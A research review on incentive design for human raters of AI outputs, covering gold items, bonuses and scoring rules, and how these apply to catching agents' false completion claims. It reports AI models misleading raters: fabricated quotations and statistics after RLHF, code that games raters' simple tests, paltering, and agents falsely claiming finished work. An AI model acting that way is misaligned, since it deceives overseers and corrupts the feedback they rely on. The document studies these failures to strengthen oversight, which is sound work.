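*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same team, compares the pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checked answers that are right. With proportional pay, the company's loss falls as 1/*n*, so going from 25 checks to 100 divides the loss by four, compared with 2.4 under the bonus. Under the model's assumptions, no other scheme has a faster rate. A rater on proportional pay gains from every additional right answer, however good the score already is. The later paper adds, in favour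 of the bonus, that a pass mark shows the rater what standard the company wants and gives the company firmer control over effort.

The exponential rate returns if raters can choose only between a few distinct effort levels, such as careful and careless. Frick, Iijima and Ishii proved this in 2023, but *How Humans Help LLMs* treats that assumption as unrealistic for preference raters. The slower rate is probably the better guide for agent runs too. The assumption may look more natural there, because a rater either opens the tool outputs for a given run or doesn't, but the share of runs for which they open them over a week can vary continuously and might be 95%, 80% or half.

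The models' assumption about carelessness is a worse fit for agent runs. In the simplest model, a careless rater flips a coin, but a careless rater of agent runs is more likely to believe the closing message and approve. That rater would get every gold item with a true claim right, so only the items with false claims can show whether a rater was careful. At CrowdFlower's rate, with half of the gold items false as before, a rater would need about 42 hours to reach 25 false items and 167 hours to reach 100. For a full-time rater, the bonus could therefore be weekly if it required 25 false items, but monthly if it required 100.

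It also rules out a cheaper test that works well for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes giving raters some of the same items twice and checking whether their answers match, which needs no answer key. This catches raters who answer at random, because they contradict themselves half the time, but a rater who approves everything would get a perfect score.

### Which items to use as gold

Liu and colleagues use their theory to derive two criteria for gold items. The answer should be certain, and the item should look like the rest of the work.

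Uncertain items are a problem because a careful rater can disagree with the answer key. If 60% of careful people would prefer the first of two answers, and the key comes from one careful expert with the same tastes as everyone else, the formula in *How Humans Help LLMs* implies that a rater who considers 95% of the items agrees with the key 51.9% of the time, and one who considers 80% agrees 51.6% of the time. No affordable number of gold items could distinguish these two raters. If all careful people agreed on the answer, the two raters would match the key 97.5% and 90% of the time. On three of the paper's four real datasets, most comparisons were fairly close, and an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of a rater's answers to judge the rater's effort reasonably well. If a rater produces about 1,000 answers a week and the company assesses the rater weekly, the expert would have to redo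 between a tenth and half of the work.

Punishing raters over uncertain items can also change the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that dropping the raters whose judgments of harmful content are least consistent flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, partly because consistent raters tend to see more harm. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so it would be hard to screen for beforehand, and the results don't support treating inconsistent raters simply as bad raters.

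Agent runs have an advantage here because whether the airline issued a refund is a matter of fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in discussing a 2022 DeepMind project that asked raters whether a model had broken specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. The paper treats such questions as asking raters to detect something objective.

The second criterion, that gold items look like ordinary ones, follows from using one θ for both kinds of item. The company measures effort on the gold items and assumes that the rater makes the same effort on the rest. Some raters learn to spot the gold items and can then save their attention for them. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred, partly because a small set is easier to attack.

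The 2025 study finds golden questions cheaply with a reward model, a program trained on human choices to estimate the probability that people will prefer one answer over another. The company uses the pairs whose probability is furthest from 50% as golden questions. For the tenth of pairs furthest from 50%, the model's choices matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets tested. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern.

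A 90% match isn't good enough for an answer key on its own. If one key in ten is wrong, a perfect rater would be marked wrong on two or three of 25 gold items. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidate gold items.

The two criteria also conflict somewhat. Under the paper's criteria, gold items should follow the same distribution as ordinary ones, but the most certain pairs are by construction unusual, with the same layout but much more obvious answers. This may do little harm for preference data, since a rater who notices that the answer is obvious has already read the pair. The mismatch is more serious for agent runs, because obvious false claims may be a poor sample of the ones that go undetected.

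### Ninety raters on Prolific

The experiment took place on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each of the 90 participants saw nine questions to a chatbot, most of them asking for help with something harmful or illegal, and had to choose the safer of two answers to each. Seven pairs were ordinary items and two were gold. Participants earned £1, plus 50 pence if they got both gold items right. They were told in the description that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

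Everyone had the same two gold questions. For 45 people, the questions appeared unchanged. For the other 45, the researchers added a sentence saying that this was an attention check and telling the participant which answer to select for the bonus. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to catch people who aren't reading.

Liu and colleagues then split each half into people who got both gold items right and people who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

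| Type of gold item | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both versions, people who passed did better on the rest of the work, and the gap was wider with the ordinary-looking golden questions. The second criterion predicts this, but the evidence is weak. Over seven items, 11.1 points is less than one extra right answer per person. The two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about five points even if half of each group had passed and all the answers were independent. The test is also easy to pass by luck, since it has two items with two options each and someone clicking at random gets the bonus a quarter of the time.

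The instructed version may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers chose at random which answer the added sentence would ask for. One gold question was about using social media to make a former partner feel bad, and in the printed version the sentence asks for the second answer, which is full of cruel suggestions. The general instructions asked for the safer answer, so a conscientious participant could have followed them and failed the check. That would put some careful people in the failing group and narrow the gap, regardless of how easy the checks were to recognise.

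Careful raters would pass the gold items and do well on the others even if the bonus had no effect, so the wider gap doesn't support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the ordinary-looking items influenced behavior more. The experiment shows that gold items can help sort good raters from poor ones. Finding out whether the bonus made anyone better would have required a group with the same items and no bonus, but everyone in this study had the same offer. Comparing the two halves' overall accuracy would at least have shown whether one type of check led to better work, but the paper reports passers and failers separately.

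### Obvious gold and subtle false claims

The gold items in the experiment were extremely clear. A reward model trained on the same dataset gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99%. The ordinary pairs were clear too, because the researchers kept only those above 90% so that they could score the answers. The study therefore compares performance on very easy and fairly easy items. It provides no evidence on whether raters who pass easy gold items will also catch difficult errors, which is the main concern with false completion claims.

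There are good reasons to doubt it. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that people drawing boxes around every object in a picture became less accurate and missed more objects as the work per picture increased. They couldn't know how much work a picture needed until they had done it. Raters of agent runs have the same problem, because a short run with no false claims and a long one with a false claim on turn 140 can end with the same cheerful message.

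Differences in ability weaken the link further. Suppose one rater reads 95% of runs properly but recognises only 40% of the subtle false claims in them, while a second reads 80% and recognises 70%. Both spot every obvious false claim in the runs they read, and approve the runs they don't read. The first rater then catches 95% of the easy gold items and 38% of the subtle false claims, while the second catches 80% and 56%. If the pass mark on the gold items is 90%, only the first rater gets the bonus, despite missing more of the subtle claims, which are the ones that matter.

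If the bonus persuaded the second rater to read 95% of runs, that rater would catch about 67% of the subtle claims instead of 56%. But this assumes that passing the gold items takes the same kind of reading as catching a subtle claim. If the false gold items all share one flaw, such as a missing refund call, a rater can pass by searching each record for the word "refund", and a larger bonus would only make the rater do that search more reliably.

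Making all the gold items subtle in response would measure effort poorly. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses the usual measure, Fisher information, which describes how much one answer reveals about θ. For the first rater above, at an effort of about 0.9, an obvious false claim carries 16 times as much information about effort as a subtle one. Most of this rater's misses on subtle items come from not recognising the problem, so a miss is weak evidence about whether they read the run. A bonus based on those items would depend largely on luck and knowledge, and the rater could do little to earn it by trying harder.

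The first criterion is easier to satisfy than this suggests, because the answer must be certain but need not be obvious. For preference questions, a certain answer is also an obvious one, since the only evidence that it is right is that nearly everyone picks it. With an agent run, the employer can know for certain that a claim is false, having removed or altered the refund call, even if most raters would miss it. Selecting golden questions by a reward model's certainty would lose this advantage. It would favour false claims that the model easily detects, and might also select persuasive false messages that the model rates as true with high confidence, which would put the wrong answer in the key.

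A sensible audit might include both obvious and subtle false claims and score them separately. Bonuses would depend on the obvious ones, because raters can catch them by reading. Scores on the subtle ones would be used to decide who needs training or who should get the difficult runs, as in a pilot test. Since raters couldn't tell which kind a run contained, they would have to read every run as if the bonus might depend on it, provided the obvious errors varied enough that a simple search wouldn't find them.

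## Bonuses for finding planted typos on Mechanical Turk

The Prolific study had no comparison group without a bonus. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) included such groups in a series of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where requesters post small jobs. Requesters can refuse to pay for bad work, and a refusal also lowers the worker's approval rating.

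The first job paid workers 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had inserted 20 common spelling mistakes, though workers didn't know this. For each mistake they found, workers entered the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling.

The experiment randomly assigned 1,000 workers to one of six groups after they accepted the job. Two groups heard nothing about a bonus. Two would get an extra dollar whatever they found, and two would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. In one group of each pair, workers were also told that finding a single typo would guarantee the 50 cents.

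Without the guarantee, workers offered the conditional bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers offered no bonus. Paying everyone the extra dollar had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. The $0.97 average implies that about 47% of workers offered the conditional bonus earned it. Each additional typo found therefore cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

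A gain of 1.3 typos out of 20 raises the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points. The evidence from this experiment alone is modest (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement), but the same offer produced a gain of 1.2 typos among new workers in a later experiment.

With the guarantee, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos, and those who would get the dollar anyway found 1.3 fewer. Ho and colleagues conclude that fixed pay on Mechanical Turk already works a little like a bonus, because workers fear rejection and don't know how good their work has to be. This would also explain why paying everyone more helped, since workers then had more to lose. Raters of agent runs who could lose their accounts for poor work may already have a similar incentive, in which case a bonus would add less.

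### Pass marks and bonus sizes

Ho and colleagues then varied the target for the one-dollar bonus. Depending on their group, workers had to find at least five typos, or 25%, 75% or 100% of those that other workers found. Compared with no bonus, the 25% target raised the average number of typos found by 1.1, though not significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.082), and the 75% target raised it by 1.2 (p = 0.049). The 100% group did not differ significantly from either the 75% group or the group with no bonus. Some workers may have given up because the bonus seemed out of reach.

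The five-typo target is the most interesting for anyone setting a pass mark. The article had 20 typos, so 25% of what others found was at most five, and the two targets were almost the same. Yet workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more typos than workers who knew five was enough (p < 0.001). Together, the two differences put the five-typo group about 0.8 typos below workers with no bonus, though Ho and colleagues did not test that gap.

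The five-typo workers read just as far into the article, so they hadn't stopped at the fifth typo. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers with the 25% target may have thought they needed more than five, because they didn't know how many typos there were. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' prediction that raters who know the pass mark will settle close to it. A bonus for catching three false claims a week would give raters much the same kind of target. Ho and colleagues suggest setting the target relative to other workers' results, or to known answers that workers can't see. Comparing raters with each other is riskier for agent runs, because a false claim that every rater misses won't lower anyone's score.

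For the 75% target, they also tried bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and a dollar. The 5-cent bonus made no difference. The 50-cent bonus helped, and the dollar bonus was only slightly better. On average, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found (p = 0.002). The bonuses equaled 10%, 100% and 200% of base pay, so the ones that worked were very generous by the standards of a salaried job. The experiment can't show whether workers responded to the percentage or the dollar amount. Bonuses for checking agent runs may need to be larger still, because raters who approve everything without checking are nearly always right when false claims are rare.

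### Where effort helps

Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other jobs, again with a base payment of 50 cents and a bonus of a dollar. In one, workers judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Half the pairs were, and the rest had small differences. Workers earned the bonus for getting at least 80% right. The researchers invited 200 people to each version so that workers couldn't choose the best-paid one. Those with the conditional bonus gave more correct answers than every other group, including people who earned $1.50 regardless. Workers who knew about the flat $1.50 in advance did not perform significantly differently from those who received a dollar of it as a surprise, which suggests that workers weren't just showing gratitude for an unexpected gift.

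The bonus did little or nothing for the other two jobs. For handwriting recognition, 220 workers typed out the words in two images. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so there wasn't much to improve. On the harder image, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it (p = 0.055). For audio transcription, 400 workers listened to ten short clips of speakers with strong accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but none of the three bonus targets improved it significantly. Workers misheard mostly the same words with or without a bonus.

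Ho and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a job is effort-responsive, meaning that people do it better when they try harder. They borrowed the idea from Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 papers on performance pay in laboratory experiments. Ho and colleagues used time as a rough measure of effort and checked whether, among workers without a bonus, the slower ones did better.

| Job | Improvement associated with each extra minute | Effect of the conditional bonus |
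|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more typos found | 1.2 to 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing images | 0.17 more correct answers | Significantly more correct answers |
| Handwriting recognition | None that was significant | None overall, possibly a small gain on the harder image |
| Audio transcription | None that was significant | None that was significant |

They derive a pilot test from this. Before offering a bonus, an employer gives the job to a few people at fixed pay and plots the quality of their work against the time they took. A bonus may be worth trying if the slower workers did clearly better, but probably isn't otherwise.

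The test is easy to run, but it only shows a correlation. People who take longer over an article may also be better spellers or more conscientious. But in transcription, someone who struggles with an accent will probably replay the clip, so the weakest listeners may also be the slowest, which could hide a real benefit from careful listening. The agreement between the two right-hand columns also rests on only four jobs, which is little evidence for a general rule. Still, the sizes of the effects are plausible. If the link between time and typos found in proofreading is causal, finding 1.3 more typos would take about three extra minutes, on jobs that averaged 8.8 minutes.

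### The worker's calculation

Ho and colleagues summarise their explanation in a formula for what a worker expects to gain from work of quality *q*:

*U*(*q*) = *p* · Pr(base | *q*) + *b* · Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, and *c*(*q*) is the worker's cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of that quality. Workers in this model think they might lose the base payment, which standard economic models usually treat as certain. This is why raising the base payment can improve their work and guaranteeing it can make their work worse.

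The simplest case has only two options, careful and careless work. Suppose that careful proofreading costs the worker an extra 25 cents' worth of effort. The worker thinks it raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 100%, the chance of meeting a demanding bonus target from 20% to 70%, and the chance of meeting an easy one from 90% to 100%. These invented figures reproduce the pattern in the experiments:

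| Offer | Extra pay the worker expects from being careful | Worth 25 cents of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents, guaranteed | 0 cents | No |
| 50 cents | 10 cents | No |
| 50 cents and a dollar for everyone | 30 cents | Yes |
| 50 cents and a dollar for a demanding target | 60 cents | Yes |
| 50 cents and 5 cents for a demanding target | 12.5 cents | No |
| 50 cents and a dollar for an easy target | 20 cents | No |

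If the effort of working carefully felt as bad to workers as losing a dollar, no offer in the table would be enough to make them do it. The model represents jobs that aren't effort-responsive this way. If the effort felt only as bad as losing 5 cents, most people would work carefully for the ordinary 50 cents, and the bonus would be wasted. Ho and colleagues think this partly explains the handwriting result.

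Trust also matters, because the probabilities are the worker's own guesses. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0% said a bonus would increase their effort, but some added that it would do so only if the requester had a good reputation. Their main worry was that the bonus might never arrive. Raters who are paid according to secret gold items have to trust their employer a lot, because they can't check the score.

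### Why earlier trials disagreed

Earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk had given conflicting results. Harris (2011), cited by Ho and colleagues, found that performance pay made workers slower and more accurate at judging CVs. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared financial and social incentives for a content analysis job, and quality varied little across the 14 schemes they tried. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30, the same 10% that had no effect on proofreading.

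In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found that neither quality nor effort differed significantly between bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents. Workers either clicked a moving button as often as possible for three minutes or looked for five differences between two pictures, for a base pay of 1 cent per task. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and no group worked without a bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that all four bonuses may have been large enough to get people's full effort, so a larger one couldn't increase it.

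This is a reasonable way to reconcile the trials, though Ho and colleagues arrived at it afterwards and the jobs differed in more than bonus size. In the same study by Yin and colleagues, each worker did two tasks in a row, and the bonus changed in between for some. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, workers' performance on the second pair of pictures dropped by 0.62 differences out of five, relative to the change among workers who had 4 cents throughout. A rater who gets used to a large bonus during a trial may do worse work after the employer cuts it than if the bonus had always been small.

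A bonus on some items can also change how people treat the rest. In Yin, Chen and Sun (2014), *Monetary Interventions in Crowdsourcing Task Switching*, workers answered 96 quick questions about coloured words, and a few questions carried a visible 2-cent bonus for a correct answer within a second. Workers became faster on the bonus questions without losing accuracy, but on the others they became faster and slightly less accurate. They seem to have treated the one-second limit as a goal for every question. A bonus based even partly on the number of finished runs could encourage agent raters to skim.

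### Later trials and reviews

A more recent experiment is closer to the work that AI companies pay for. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) paid 307 people £4.50 each to label images. Some could earn another £3 for accuracy, and the instructions ranged from vague standards to precise rules. The bonus improved accuracy by 3%, while precise rules improved it by 14% compared with vague standards. People who had both the bonus and precise rules were the most accurate, at about 87%, and took the longest, at 3.4 seconds per image. Laux and colleagues found that the rules were more cost-efficient than the bonus. Agent runs take minutes rather than seconds, but it would still make sense to tell raters exactly what counts as proof of a refund before paying them extra to look for it.

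Reviews of the wider research are more discouraging. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, combined 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals. The outcomes included school grades, blood donations and performance at work. After correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results, Cala and colleagues found effects close to zero in field experiments, whatever the size of the reward. In laboratory experiments, they found a weak correlation of 0.07 between incentives and performance. An older review of 39 articles, which Condly et al. (2003) summarise, found that financial incentives had a correlation of 0.34 with how much people did, but only 0.08 with how well they did it.

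These averages mix very different activities, so they don't refute a result about proofreading, but they are a reason not to expect much from a bonus without a trial. The gap between quantity and quality also matters, because the number of typos found is partly a measure of quantity. An employer wants raters to make better judgments, and more rejections help only if they are correct.

### The pilot test on agents' reports

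No published study seems to have run this pilot test on agent runs, so any forecast of its results is a guess. The results would probably depend on why each claim is false. Suppose an agent says it has fixed a login bug. A rater who reads to the end of the record will notice if the agent never saved the edited file, but the rater has to understand the code to notice that a saved edit doesn't fix the bug.

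Raters should catch more false claims of the first kind when they put in more effort. When an agent claims to have read all 300 files in a folder, the rater can compare the list of files with the ones it opened. This is dull work, but every minute covers more files. More effort should also help raters find an error message that the agent ignored, or a test count that doesn't match the log. The missing refund is slightly different, because a rater might read a single run for nine minutes without learning anything and find the answer in the tenth. A steady link between time spent and false claims caught would appear only over many runs.

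Other false claims are more like the accented speech. For instance, some of OpenAI's contractors missed planted bugs because they didn't know the Python library involved. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics would have the same problem with a flawed proof.

Some mistakes take both effort and knowledge to catch, such as that of the agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository. A patient rater will see the repository's name in the record, but will recognise the mistake only if they know which one the user meant. The employer could put the right name in the instructions, so that catching the mistake would take only effort.

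An employer could include both kinds of gold item in the pilot, pair each with a matching item whose claim is true, and plot the results for each kind separately. A single average might show a moderate benefit from extra time even if the time helped raters find missing records but not bugs. Comparing raters on the same run also matters, because longer runs take more time and are probably harder, which could make it look as if working slowly lowers accuracy.

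Randomly assigning the time would give better evidence than Ho and colleagues' plot. Some raters could have ten minutes for a run and others 25, with the same pay for each run. If the second group catches more missing refunds but no more subtle bugs, a bonus is worth trying for the refunds, and the bugs should go to people with more expertise. (Having more time isn't the same as using it, so a lack of difference would be harder to interpret.)

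### Paying for false alarms

The pilot should record false alarms as well as detections. In the proofreading experiments, Ho and colleagues counted only the real typos that workers found. Reporting correctly spelled words didn't lower a worker's count, so the results can't show whether the bonus made people more accurate or just readier to report errors. The problem was probably small there because workers had to type a line number and a correction for each report, but rejecting an agent run may take one click. If raters earned a bonus for catching 75% of the planted false claims, with no penalty for other rejections, they could earn it every time by rejecting every run.

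The image job was better protected. Half the pairs were identical, so a worker who gave the same answer to every pair got 50%, well short of the 80% needed for the bonus. Without that even mix, such as on a queue with few false claims, a rater could reach 80% by approving everything. A safer bonus would require both catching false gold items and approving true ones, for example at least 75% of the false and 90% of the true. Asking raters to point to the failed or missing step would also make a rejection about as much work as reporting a typo.

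## Raters paid for accuracy who were misled anyway: the 2024 RLHF study

A bonus that requires raters both to approve true claims and to catch false ones is hard to earn without checking, but it still may not produce accurate verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people extra for correct verdicts on a set of outputs. About half the outputs were wrong, so a rater who approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. In the worst case, the raters approved 70% of the wrong answers.

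In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this makes answers more accurate or just more convincing.

### The tasks, the raters and the pay

In the reading comprehension task, the model got a question about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a programming puzzle. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on test inputs they wrote themselves. The raters' decisions were compared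 with the answers of several people who had no time limit on the reading questions, and with the results of an average of 34 automatic tests per puzzle.

The reading task more closely matches false completion claims. The model's argument is like an agent's final message, and the passage is like the record a rater should check it against. The programming task is more like judging the work an agent hands over.

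Wen and colleagues had already screened these raters for carelessness. For the reading task, they hired 45 people through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and had each judge ten practice arguments. They removed the least accurate, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. To judge the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly computing and engineering students, and kept 10. They rejected people whose verdicts looked like ChatGPT's work or who had blamed a program for failing a badly written test.

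Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who used the full three minutes each time would earn between $30 and $60 an hour. On the programming task, they earned between $1 and $9 per verdict, depending on whether it was right and how confident they said they were. These terms were generous, since being right doubled the pay on the reading task, and a bonus of that relative size had improved proofreading on Mechanical Turk.

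### What the raters missed

For each task, Wen and colleagues compared a model that had only learned to imitate good examples with the same model after RLHF. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the results don't show how often people would miss errors by current agents.

For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and once with one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. None of the training used the paid raters' verdicts.

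Raters approved more of the wrong answers and programs after RLHF in all three comparisons.

| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

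The miss rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 in each comparison, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Approval of all outputs, right and wrong, rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved.

One error rate in the table is worse than guessing, partly because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, which is an error when the answer is right. The same rule lowers the miss rates, since a rater who was unsure about a wrong answer was counted as correctly rejecting it.

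The increase was fairly consistent across raters. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading comparisons (p = 0.003 for both) and for nine of the ten programming raters (p = 0.049). The programming result is the weakest statistically, as expected with only ten raters.

Rarity can't explain the misses either, since about half the answers were wrong.

### Why trying harder didn't help

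The raters seem to have worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The time limits left little room for a bonus to improve accuracy. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Raters had three minutes, so even those who wanted the extra $1.50 had to choose which parts to read, and the model's argument probably influenced that choice.

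After RLHF, the model was better at making wrong answers look well supported. It invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, while the earlier model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. The earlier model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which revealed the error. Raters could have exposed an invented quotation by looking for it in the passage, so they could probably have avoided some of the misses even in three minutes. The model also used real quotations out of context, which are harder to catch.

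RLHF also made wrong programs harder for raters to catch. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, but raters found the fault only in the earlier one. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which were the kind raters wrote. The later programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters found the code harder to read and relied even more on testing it.

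With a bonus, these raters might have written a sixth simple test, but the program would probably have passed that too. To catch the error, they needed a different kind of test, such as one with very large inputs. Someone checking an agent's report that "all tests pass" has a similar problem, because rerunning the tests only confirms what the agent said.

### Was RLHF the cause?

Later work raised serious doubts about the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the model had seen only the beginning of each story during RLHF. In 86% to 88% of cases, this didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was true. Training under these conditions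 could make the model more persuasive without teaching it to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the training with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout the original training. The full stories accounted for most of the difference. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of each story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't test whether it stopped falling because of the newer model or because they prompted the model to reason before answering. They also didn't repeat the part of the study with human raters.

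A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The original paper doesn't mention either choice and presents its training as standard, though the reply may fairly describe some rating work. The critics also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect there.

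The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers of this kind, but it does much less to weaken the evidence about raters. Whatever made the trained models' wrong answers convincing, raters approved most of them, even though they could see the whole passage and stood to earn a bonus for accuracy.

Later studies found related effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On a set of shopping questions, the model also made more unverified claims and more often paltered, or misled people with true statements. But the raters scored satisfaction rather than accuracy, so this is evidence about the model more than about careful raters.

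In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study closer to rating work, raters checked the accuracy of single sentences, including many that an AI assistant was unsure about. When they saw the assistant's judgment with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments seemed to reduce this, but it also didn't help them when the assistant was right, so they may have ignored the arguments. An agent's closing message usually gives a judgment and reasons for it, the same combination that misled those raters.

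### The missing comparison group

Wen and colleagues were comparing models and had no reason to vary the pay. They offered every rater a bonus, so the study can't measure the bonus's effect. Without the bonus, raters might have missed 80% of the wrong answers instead of 65%, or they might still have missed 65%.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also has no unpaid comparison group. People took a quiz while a person or a language model tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer, and all the quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

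One way to make the comparison is to vary what people know about the pay. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers told only a randomly chosen group of participants about a possible £6 bonus before they questioned a language model. The bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated the participant's questions became more accurate, so it was a less direct reward than pay for correct verdicts. An employer could use the same design with an ordinary accuracy bonus and compare the two groups' miss and false alarm rates.

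### A pay rule that rewarded certainty

The pay for the programming task gave raters a reason to sound certain. They had to either choose a verdict and say whether they were 100% or 75% confident in it, or say they were unsure.

| Verdict | Pay |
|---|---|
| Right, with 100% confidence | $9 |
| Right, with 75% confidence | $4 |
| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, with 75% confidence | $2 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | $1 |

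Let *p* be the chance that the rater's verdict is right. Claiming full confidence earns an average of 9*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 8*p* dollars. Claiming 75% confidence earns an average of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p* dollars, and "unsure" always earns $2. Full confidence therefore pays more on average than 75% confidence whenever *p* is above 1/6. "Unsure" never pays more than 75% confidence, because even a wrong verdict at 75% confidence earns $2.

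A rater choosing between two verdicts can always pick one with at least a 50% chance of being right, well above 1/6.

| Chance of being right | 100% confidence | 75% confidence | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 95% | $8.60 | $3.90 | $2.00 |

Raters who wanted to earn the most would have claimed to be certain about every program, even those they had no idea about. Wen and colleagues knew the rule didn't reward honest confidence. They deliberately discouraged "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

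The raters didn't take full advantage of the pay rule. After RLHF, most of the additional wrong programs they approved were ones they rated 75% likely to be correct. If a program really had a 75% chance of being correct, choosing that rating instead of full confidence halved the rater's expected pay, from $7.00 to $3.50. Dislike of risk doesn't explain this well, since full confidence lowered the worst possible payment by only a dollar. Wen and colleagues suggest that the raters knew the puzzles were hard and didn't want to declare a program free of bugs. The raters may also not have calculated their expected pay, which few people would do in the middle of a ten-minute task.

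Either way, the raters weren't responding closely to the details of their pay. This makes it harder to treat the study as a test of what strong incentives can do, and it suggests that fine-tuning a payment formula may not improve verdicts much.

### Paying for honest doubt

The employer could have used a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people the highest expected pay for reporting what they really believe. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used such a rule for quiz answers. The participant answers a question and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The computer draws a random number *X* in the same range. If *X* is below *c*, the participant wins a prize for a right answer. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize with probability *X*.

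In effect, the participant says how good a lottery would have to be before they would swap their answer for it. Someone who is 70% sure but claims 90% would turn down a lottery with an 80% chance of winning and keep an answer with a 70% chance. If the true confidence is *p* and the stated confidence is *c*, the overall chance of winning is *pc* + (1 − *c*²)/2, which is highest when *c* = *p*. The penalty for exaggerating can be small, though. A participant who is 75% sure but claims to be certain lowers their chance of winning from 78.1% to 75%.

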